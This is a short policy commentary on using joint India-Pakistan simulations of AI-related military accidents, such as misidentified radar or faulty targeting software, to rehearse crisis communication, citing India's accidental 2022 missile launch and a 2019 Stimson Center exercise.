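Afzal recommends simulations of AI risks as part of defence talks between the United States and India. These could show Indian officers how a misidentified radar or an overconfident targeting program might affect a crisis. But they would exclude Pakistani officers, who would have to interpret India's mistake. A better exercise would include both countries and start with an accident, such as a missile crossing the border while each side's software produces a different explanation. Rehearsing this before India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022 might have shown that nobody in India had a clear duty to call Pakistan in the first few minutes.

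Neither military would want to reveal real weaknesses in its systems. Pakistan's network also includes Chinese equipment, and China may not want Indian officers to learn how it fails. Retired officers could avoid these problems by using invented software with known faults, in an exercise like the Stimson Center's in 2019. They could meet without formal talks between the governments. But they no longer command anything, so each military would have to invite them to brief the officers who now run its operations rooms.
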